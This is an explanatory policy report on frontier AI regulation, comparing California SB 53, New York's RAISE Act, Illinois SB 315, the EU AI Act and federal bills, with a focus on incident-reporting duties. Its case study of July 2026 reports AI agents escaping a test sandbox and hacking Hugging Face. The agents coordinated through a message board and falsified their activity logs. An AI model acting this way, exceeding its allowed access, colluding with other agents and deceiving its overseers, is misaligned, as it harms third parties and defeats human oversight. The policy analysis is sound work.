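# AI regulation between no rules and a pause: reporting, standards, licensing, emergency preparedness and public-private partnerships

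## What lies between leaving AI developers alone and pausing AI?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, standards and official powers that governments use to oversee the companies that build the most capable AI. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Several American laws and bills define it as a model trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has begun to.

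Most of these laws and bills aim at catastrophic risk, which has a fairly precise legal meaning in the United States. The July 2026 text of a House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the same office, the incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help, not otherwise publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes much of what people fear from AI, such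 as lost jobs or biased hiring software.

### The two poles

At one end, a government relies on existing laws and companies' restraint. The legislative framework the White House published in March 2026 came close to this position. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes the framework as opposing any new federal rulemaking body for AI and leaving oversight to existing agencies and industry-led standards. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Donald Trump. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as letting internal and external auditors assess safety. Existing law, including fraud and computer-crime statutes, binds AI companies like anyone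 else, but it applies mostly after harm is done. A company that holds back voluntarily may also lose ground to one that does not.

The opposite extreme is a pause, which would halt the development of all AI models above some level of capability. In early December 2026, the group Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign for one, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a narrower but permanent ban on "superintelligence". Their definition, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing* (2026), includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance.

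Another option is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without halting them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed legislation to do this. In a post reported by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar replied that slowing down was not enough.

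The Trump administration began 2026 asking for minimal rules, but by December it was in practice approving new models before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one Senate bill's approval requirement as a formal version of what the administration already does.

### The instruments and what each gives a government

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, was an early and influential plan for the middle ground. Its contributors included academics and staff of AI companies. It argues that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop users from misusing a released model, and capabilities spread quickly to other people. The paper proposes that governments and others develop safety standards, that developers register and report so regulators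 can see what is going on, and that some mechanism secure compliance. Its options for compliance range from self-regulation, through a supervisor with enforcement powers, to licences for developing or deploying frontier models. It also warns that licensing could entrench the largest companies.

The federal government first tried a small part of this in October 2023, when President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Federal policy then turned to removing obstacles to AI innovation, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, while states continued to pass their own laws.

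The list of instruments has since grown, and they can be sorted by what a government gets from each. Reporting gives it information. A law can require a developer to publish its safety framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks, and to tell a public office about any "critical safety incident". The exact definition varies by law, but typical examples are the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a loss of control over the model.

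A government that knows what happened still needs a way to judge whether the developer did enough to prevent it. Technical standards provide one. They are written specifications of tests, limits or practices that someone can check a developer against. Many legal criteria are much vaguer. Under the July FRONTIER text, for example, a developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest assessors could disagree about whether the precautions for the same model meet that test.

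In an audit, an outsider compares a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework or with a standard. Several bills would give part of this work to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government approves to assess developers' safety measures.

Licensing forbids an activity, such as releasing a model, until an authority approves it, so the burden of delay falls on the developer. With emergency orders, the developer may proceed until the government orders it to suspend or restrict a particular model for a limited time, which requires the government to notice the danger first.

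Preparedness means having people, plans and legal powers ready before anything goes wrong. It is useful even alongside the other instruments, because they can fail and because someone running a stolen or foreign model will not apply for a licence. Partnerships help governments get cooperation from the companies, which hold the models and much of the expertise. Government testers such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, depend heavily on access that developers agree to give. Another option is liability, which makes developers pay for the harm their models cause.

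These instruments depend on one another. A licensing office without a standard must rely on its own discretion, and if nobody checks whether developers meet a standard, regulators have only the developers' word that they do. This is why the federal bills combine several instruments, and why arguments over a bill are often about which one should come first.

### The evidence dilemma

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. According to a legislative analysis, *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), the bill would have required risk assessments, safeguards and third-party audits before release, prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored where people used them,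 but he agreed with its author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

Newsom then convened a working group of scholars, who published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report treated his difficulty as a general one and called it the "evidence dilemma", a term also used in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. Evidence about a new technology's severe risks is thin at first. A government that acts early may choose the wrong rule, and the rule may be hard to change once companies, auditors and agencies have adapted to it. Waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm, and some harms cannot be undone.

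The 10²⁶ threshold is a good example of a rule that could become outdated. Training computation is easy to measure and was a reasonable stand-in for capability when governments adopted it. If developers learn to achieve dangerous capabilities with smaller training runs, the most worrying models could fall below the threshold. According to Trahan's office, the July FRONTIER text lets officials raise the coverage thresholds by rule, but the office's description doesn't mention a power to lower them. Lawmakers can reduce the problem, for example by having rules expire. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the main duties on developers in a June 2026 federal draft would have expired after three years, which would have forced Congress to reconsider them.

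Delaying regulation has its own risks, and they became easier to point to in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had escaped an internal test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. WLRN reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson still said in September that AI legislation could not be rushed. In December, Hashim and colleagues criticized a bill they otherwise admired as too slow, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

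The dilemma is less serious for some instruments than for others. A government can require incident reports while it knows little, and it will learn from them. A licensing authority, by contrast, has to decide at the start what counts as safe enough. The California working group therefore emphasized transparency, incident reporting, outside assessment and whistleblower protection, and SB 53, the law California passed three months later, is mostly about transparency and reporting. A weakness of this approach is that information protects people only if someone acts on it, and a legislature can keep collecting evidence to put off a decision it finds inconvenient.

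### The laws and bills

Seven texts come up repeatedly in this debate. Four are law and three were before Congress, or on their way there, in December 2026.

| Law or bill | Who brought it | Date | Coverage | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State Sen. Scott Wiener | Became law September 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
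| New York RAISE Act | State Sen. Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores | Became law December 2025 | Same two tiers as California | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois legislature, with support from both parties | Passed May 2026 | Frontier developers, on similar lines to California; adds third-party audits | Enacted |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Entered into force August 2024 | General-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
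| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | July 2026; Trahan's revision November 2026 | All developers above 10²⁶ operations, with two higher tiers by revenue and spending | July text in House committee; Obernolte has not joined the revision |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Outline November 2026; draft text December | Frontier models, before internal or external deployment | Discussion draft |
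| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | 3 December 2026 | Advanced models, before release | New in the Senate |

The three state laws resemble one another by design. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with the language of SB 53, Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline* reported. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the same structure in the state laws it compares, in which the computing threshold alone determines whether a company is a frontier developer, and revenue determines only whether it has the heavier duties of a large one. DLA Piper identifies the Illinois law as the only one of the three to require third-party audits, and Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) called it the strongest framework in the country.

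The EU AI Act is a much broader law, covering AI in hiring, credit and many other uses. Frontier models fall under its chapter on general-purpose AI. The duties in that chapter took effect on 2 August 2025, according to The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter. A later amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

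The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft, the Great American AI Act, and began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Every developer above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also retain an IVO for continuous assessment. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts this top tier at roughly five companies. Its author had complained that the June draft exempted any developer with little revenue, however much capital it had, and welcomed the July text for closing that gap. The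 gap is only partly closed, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spends billions and sells nothing would still need no safety framework or audit.

On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays Politico's account of the changes. The revision would widen incident reporting. It would also require developers to disclose their use of AI to build the next generation of AI with few people involved (recursive self-improvement), and to submit to audits of that use. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Trahan has said she is still talking to Obernolte.

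According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act and the two newer bills would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on IVOs. MONITOR also uses IVOs but requires approval before release, which makes it a licensing bill. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government standards, and it is the only one of the three that would let officials limit the pace of development. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, though Trump can still veto what they pass.

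Supporters of federal rules have disagreed most about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Technology companies want a single rulebook. Their trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Opponents answer that the states have passed the only American statutes on frontier safety, so a weak federal law could leave people with less protection than they have now. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The June 2026 draft would have displaced, for three years, state rules on how developers build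 models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it the best federal framework yet proposed but still judged it net-negative because of that clause. The July text narrowed the override to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, which were the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. By December all three federal bills left stronger state laws standing. The election explains much of the shift, because Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Preserving state authority has some Republican support too. Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, said in the release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026),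 from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, that the bill leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. A federal minimum also reduces the risk from the evidence dilemma somewhat, since states can add to a federal rule that proves too weak. The drawback is that companies keep some of the patchwork they object to, and somebody, probably a court, will have to decide which state laws are stronger.

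## What must developers report, and do the reports reach the government?

Incident reporting is the least restrictive of the instruments. A developer can build and release what it likes, but it must tell a public office when something goes badly wrong. California, New York and Illinois all legally require this of frontier developers, the EU has its own version, and the FRONTIER Act would create a federal requirement.

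One reason to require reports is early warning. The legislature found in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that authorities need timely reports to monitor and respond to dangerous new capabilities. If officials learn that a model has escaped its developer's control the week it happens, they can warn likely targets and ask other developers whether they have seen anything similar. Over time, reports can help companies learn from each other's failures. Frontier developers build similar systems by similar methods, so a failure at one may well recur at another that never heard about it. Reports also supply evidence for later rules. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build that evidence without freezing the technology.

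Each purpose requires a somewhat different report. A warning must be fast and name the company and the model. Learning requires an account of causes and remedies that competitors can read, and it benefits from reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Evidence for legislators requires a definition of reportable events that is broad enough to cover the important ones and stays the same from year to year.

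### The duties compared

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

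Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report such an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be a police force or another public safety agency, so Cal OES may not be the first to hear about an emergency.

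Developers above the law's revenue threshold must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs both kinds of submission to one confidential online portal, which members of the public can also use.

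The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four-part definition, but New York's deadline is much shorter. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe one has, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, with a duty to report only once an incident had definitely occurred, but legislative leaders talked her out of it, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The change in what triggers a report may matter more than the shorter deadline, since a company that has to report only what it has "discovered" can spend weeks investigating before the deadline starts to run.

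The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses California's definition of an incident. Developers must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. The shared definition lets developers use one compliance process for all three states, but the other two now share any gap in California's definition.

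The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" differently, as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Article 3). Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report such incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must also analyse the root cause. OpenAI and Anthropic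 signed the Code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act keeps the American categories of incident but drops the requirement of injury. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, developers would have to report unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control even without injury. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risk from their models, including models they use only internally.

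| Law or bill | Who reports incidents | To whom | Deadline | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | All frontier developers | Cal OES | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if life is in danger | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymized annual report from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | All frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | Exempt; anonymized annual report from January 2028 |
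| Illinois SB 315 | All frontier developers | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | Exempt; anonymized annual report by January 2029 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
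| FRONTIER Act (July text) | All frontier developers | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours | Confidential channel, due within 180 days of enactment |

According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), a House bill introduced on 25 June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities. Officials could then learn about a dangerous model before it caused harm. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill, which would send reports of major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and override some state reporting laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

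The state laws are better suited to early warning than to learning from incidents. A report to Cal OES must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and must say whether the incident involved internal use. The developer does not have to explain the cause or describe a remedy, and amending the report later is optional. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The statute's reporting section does not provide for sharing them with other developers, who will see at most the anonymized annual summary.

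Enforcement is also uneven. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a frontier developer with little revenue must report but faces no penalty under that clause if it doesn't. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

### The breakouts of 2026

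The first real test of the reporting rules came in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an automated attacker had breached its systems. Days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had been running an internal test of how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face after inferring that it might hold the test's answers. OpenAI had asked them to hack, but not to attack anyone outside the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion several days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

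The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says two models were involved, while KQED cites a Bloomberg report of three. Many copies were running at once. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board the agents were using to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

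METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it, and on limited terms. They examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A government that relies on voluntary disclosure gets roughly the same kind of information, with plenty of detail about the models but very little about what the company knew and when.

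A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that a different unreleased model had left its test environment and posted material to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their AI systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' live systems. In early September, Reuters connected OpenAI to another incident, in which agents had taken over a German website in May. Nobody had disclosed that incident, and the public learned of it from journalists about four months after it happened.

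On 10 August the California Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

### Would any of the laws have required a report?

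SB 53's clause on model weights does not apply, as no account describes a theft of OpenAI's weights and nobody was injured. The clause on catastrophic harm comes closer to applying, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and the agents carried out this one by themselves. But it does not apply either, since Baker Botts finds that none of the incidents the leading laboratories have recently disclosed reached the definition's thresholds for casualties or property damage.

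The clause on loss of control excludes the July event because it covers only a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". Without those words it would cover the event, since OpenAI's models acted outside their test environment, against a company OpenAI had no permission to attack, and without OpenAI's knowledge. The bill was broader before. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions that the bill's supporters made to its opponents, one of which limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

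The remaining clause, deception, is the hardest to apply and the only one that does not require harm. SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation was designed to measure hacking. An agent that falsifies its activity log during a hacking test is arguably deceiving its developer outside the exclusion. The developer would still have to conclude that the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the statute does not define, but a successful, unsupervised attack on another company is reasonable evidence of it.

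Snow's answer was therefore probably right on the clauses that require harm, but open to challenge on deception. METR and Redwood Research also published their findings in late August, after he had testified. The case shows how much depends on the developer's own classification, because a company first reads its logs, then decides whether the facts amount to a critical safety incident, and reports only if it decides they do.

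Under the New York and Illinois laws, the outcome would depend on the same wording, with one difference in the deception clause. A developer that found falsified logs would have to report within 72 hours of having reason to believe an incident had occurred, even if its inquiry was unfinished. New York's law was not yet in force in July.

The FRONTIER Act would very likely have required a report, because its definition includes "loss of control" even without injury. But the summary from Trahan's office does not explain the term. A narrow reading might cover only cases where the developer cannot stop the model, and OpenAI could presumably have shut down its agents if it had noticed them.

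It is unclear whether European law required a report of the July event. Under the Code of Practice, a serious cybersecurity breach involving a signatory's model is reportable within five days, and the July event fits that description well. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. According to KQED, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved and described another as a more capable "pre-release" model. The duty to report would depend on whether the model already on the market, if there was one, played a large enough part, which is awkward because the unreleased model was the more capable of the two.

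SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have handled incident reporting better than any law now in force. It would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including cases where a model autonomously did something its user had not asked for. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local he believes the bill would have covered the July event. OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased, but it could not have avoided reporting just because no one was injured.

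### OpenAI's proposal and California's response

On 3 August the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, becoming the first major laboratory to do so. OpenAI had previously fought SB 1047 and, according to The Next Web, did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

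The proposed wording would cover the Hugging Face attack and, because it includes the word "could", some near misses. It would not cover a model that escaped its test environment without touching anyone's confidential data, which may describe the GitHub episode. The theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control confined to the developer's own network, would still count only if someone was hurt. These omissions are serious if the purpose is early warning, because a warning is most useful while a failure is still internal.

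The monitoring duty may be the best part of the proposal. Every deadline in these laws starts when the developer knows of an incident or has reason to believe one happened, so a company that monitors its tests poorly has less to report. OpenAI learned about its own agents' attack after the victim had stopped it, and a reporting duty alone would not penalize that delay.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release, but he found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny". Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that OpenAI gains by advertising how capable its unreleased models are and then taking credit for restraint. Both may be right about the motive, but that doesn't affect the merits of the amendment.

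OpenAI's request had little chance of success because it came only ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes legislators passing dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day. The safety measures Newsom signed on 9 September dealt with auditors. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors. Neither addresses what developers must report, and SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident appears to be unchanged.

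SB 53 provides for regular updates to only some of its definitions, although Newsom's office answered criticism by saying that the law provides for its own updating. Every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. No official has to propose changes to the definition of a critical safety incident, though the legislature can amend it at any time.

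State Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the July attack. An investigation can compel far more information than a short and plain statement provides, but it begins after an event has become public. The public knew about this attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

### How aviation and cybersecurity handle reports

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no way to pass the warning to TWA.

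The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was the response. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, alert the authorities to urgent hazards and add the reports to a database that anyone can search. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, cannot use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives penalties for people who report an inadvertent violation within ten days. Accidents must still be reported and investigated under a separate system.

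The frontier AI laws include something like this arrangement's mandatory reporting, but no equivalent of its confidential reporting. SB 53 encourages reports about incidents involving models below the frontier threshold, but it offers nothing in return for a voluntary report and does not mention near misses. A confidential system for AI would need a recipient that developers trust and that has no role in enforcement. The recipient could take reports from employees as well as companies, since engineers often see a problem before their company makes a decision about it.

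Some of the success of aviation's reporting system will be hard to copy. The system works partly because it receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from a large workforce, which makes patterns visible and individuals hard to identify. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a knowledgeable reader might recognize the developer from a description of the test. Those companies also compete on the technology the reports would describe, whereas airlines mostly do not compete on how to fly a landing approach.

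Voluntary schemes can also have low participation. Railways have a close-call reporting system that NASA also runs, and *Federal Lawmakers Roll Out New Rail Safety Bill* describes a 2026 bill that would require Amtrak and the largest freight railways to take part for two years. The sponsors evidently concluded that voluntary participation was not enough. An AI scheme could also require companies to participate while protecting what they report.

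Cybersecurity law is a closer model. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, requires companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. They must report a ransom payment within 24 hours. New York and Illinois use the same 72-hour deadline and much the same trigger.

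CIRCIA protects companies that report as required, which makes reporting promptly safer for them than staying silent. Litigants cannot obtain a company's report in discovery or use it as evidence, and regulators generally cannot base an enforcement action on information they have only because the company reported it. A company that doesn't report risks a subpoena. Information it hands over under subpoena does not get the same protection, and CISA may pass it to prosecutors or regulators.

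CIRCIA is of limited use for AI for two reasons. First, it requires reports from the organization that suffers the incident, so in a case like July's it would apply, if at all, mainly to Hugging Face rather than the developer whose models carried out the attack. Second, it has been slow to take effect. Congress left the details to CISA, which proposed a rule in April 2024 that would cover more than 300,000 organizations. CISA then missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. Congress could avoid some of this delay in an AI law by defining reportable incidents and setting the reporting deadline in the statute, as the states have done.

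### Objections to wider reporting

Much of the resistance to a broader definition comes from a fear that officials would receive too many trivial reports. Developers run enormous numbers of tests, many of them designed to provoke bad behaviour. If every case of an agent exceeding its instructions counted as a loss of control, a single company could file thousands of reports a week, and officials might miss an important one. Cal OES is a general emergency office that also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, so it has little reason to want large numbers of test logs.

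This is a good argument for limiting the definition, but not for limiting it to events that cause injury. Legislators could require an immediate report when a model reaches systems outside the developer's control, disables monitoring or copies its own weights elsewhere, and let developers summarize lesser events once a quarter. Developers could send those summaries through the quarterly channel that SB 53 already has for assessments of internal risk. A state AI office would also receive reports from perhaps a dozen frontier developers, while CISA has to prepare for reports from hundreds of thousands of organizations.

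Self-incrimination is a harder problem, because a developer that reports an incident gives prosecutors, regulators and the victim's lawyers an account of its own failure. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's models did. He called it a likely violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. OpenAI's case is different because nobody there appears to have intended the attack. American corporations have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so a legislature can compel the report, but a frightened company will tend to interpret the definition narrowly and write as little as it can. Other developers will have noticed that OpenAI's voluntary disclosure brought an investigation by the attorney general and demands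 for records from Congress.

Legislators could address this with protections like CIRCIA's. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but its reporting section does not stop anyone from using them in court or in an enforcement action. Adding that protection would probably produce fuller reports, but it would also make it somewhat harder to punish a negligent developer. Legislators could copy two limits from existing protections. CIRCIA protects the report itself, but anyone who establishes the underlying facts by other means can still use them. Aviation's waiver of penalties does not cover deliberate acts. With both limits, the loss of accountability looks modest compared with the gain in information.

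Companies also worry about leaks. An account of how a model defeated its controls could help an attacker repeat the method, and it could reveal trade secrets to competitors. A government office that collects such accounts from every leading laboratory becomes an attractive target. To guard against leaks, existing law requires Cal OES to limit access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and to leave out of its annual report anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. The FRONTIER Act would exempt assessment reports and supporting material from the federal Freedom of Information Act, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

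When only a few officials can read a report, other developers can't learn from it and voters can't tell whether anybody acted on it. Hugging Face's customers had an obvious interest in knowing what had attacked the company, and they would not have learned it from a confidential notice to Cal OES. A better arrangement would combine a technical account for the government with a short public notice of which company had an incident, whom it affected and whether it was over. California already requires something similar of businesses that suffer a data breach.

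### How many reports has the government received?

No published count shows whether the reports are reaching anyone. Neither Mission Local nor KQED gives the number Cal OES has received, and SB 53 does not require a figure before the office's first annual report, due from 1 January 2027. That report will go to the legislature and the governor in anonymized and aggregated form. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee and presided over a hearing on the subject, said in August, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

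The first annual figure may be very low, possibly zero, and a zero would be hard to interpret. It could mean that developers had no incidents, that they ignored the law, or that the law didn't cover the incidents they had. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or the takeover of the German website.

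## What would a binding technical standard for AI require?

No frontier AI law in force in the United States sets how safe a model has to be, so a developer that reports an incident to Cal OES hasn't necessarily broken any safety rule. California and Illinois require large developers to describe their precautions and then follow them, and New York will do the same from January. Judging whether those precautions are good enough requires a standard set by someone other than the developer.

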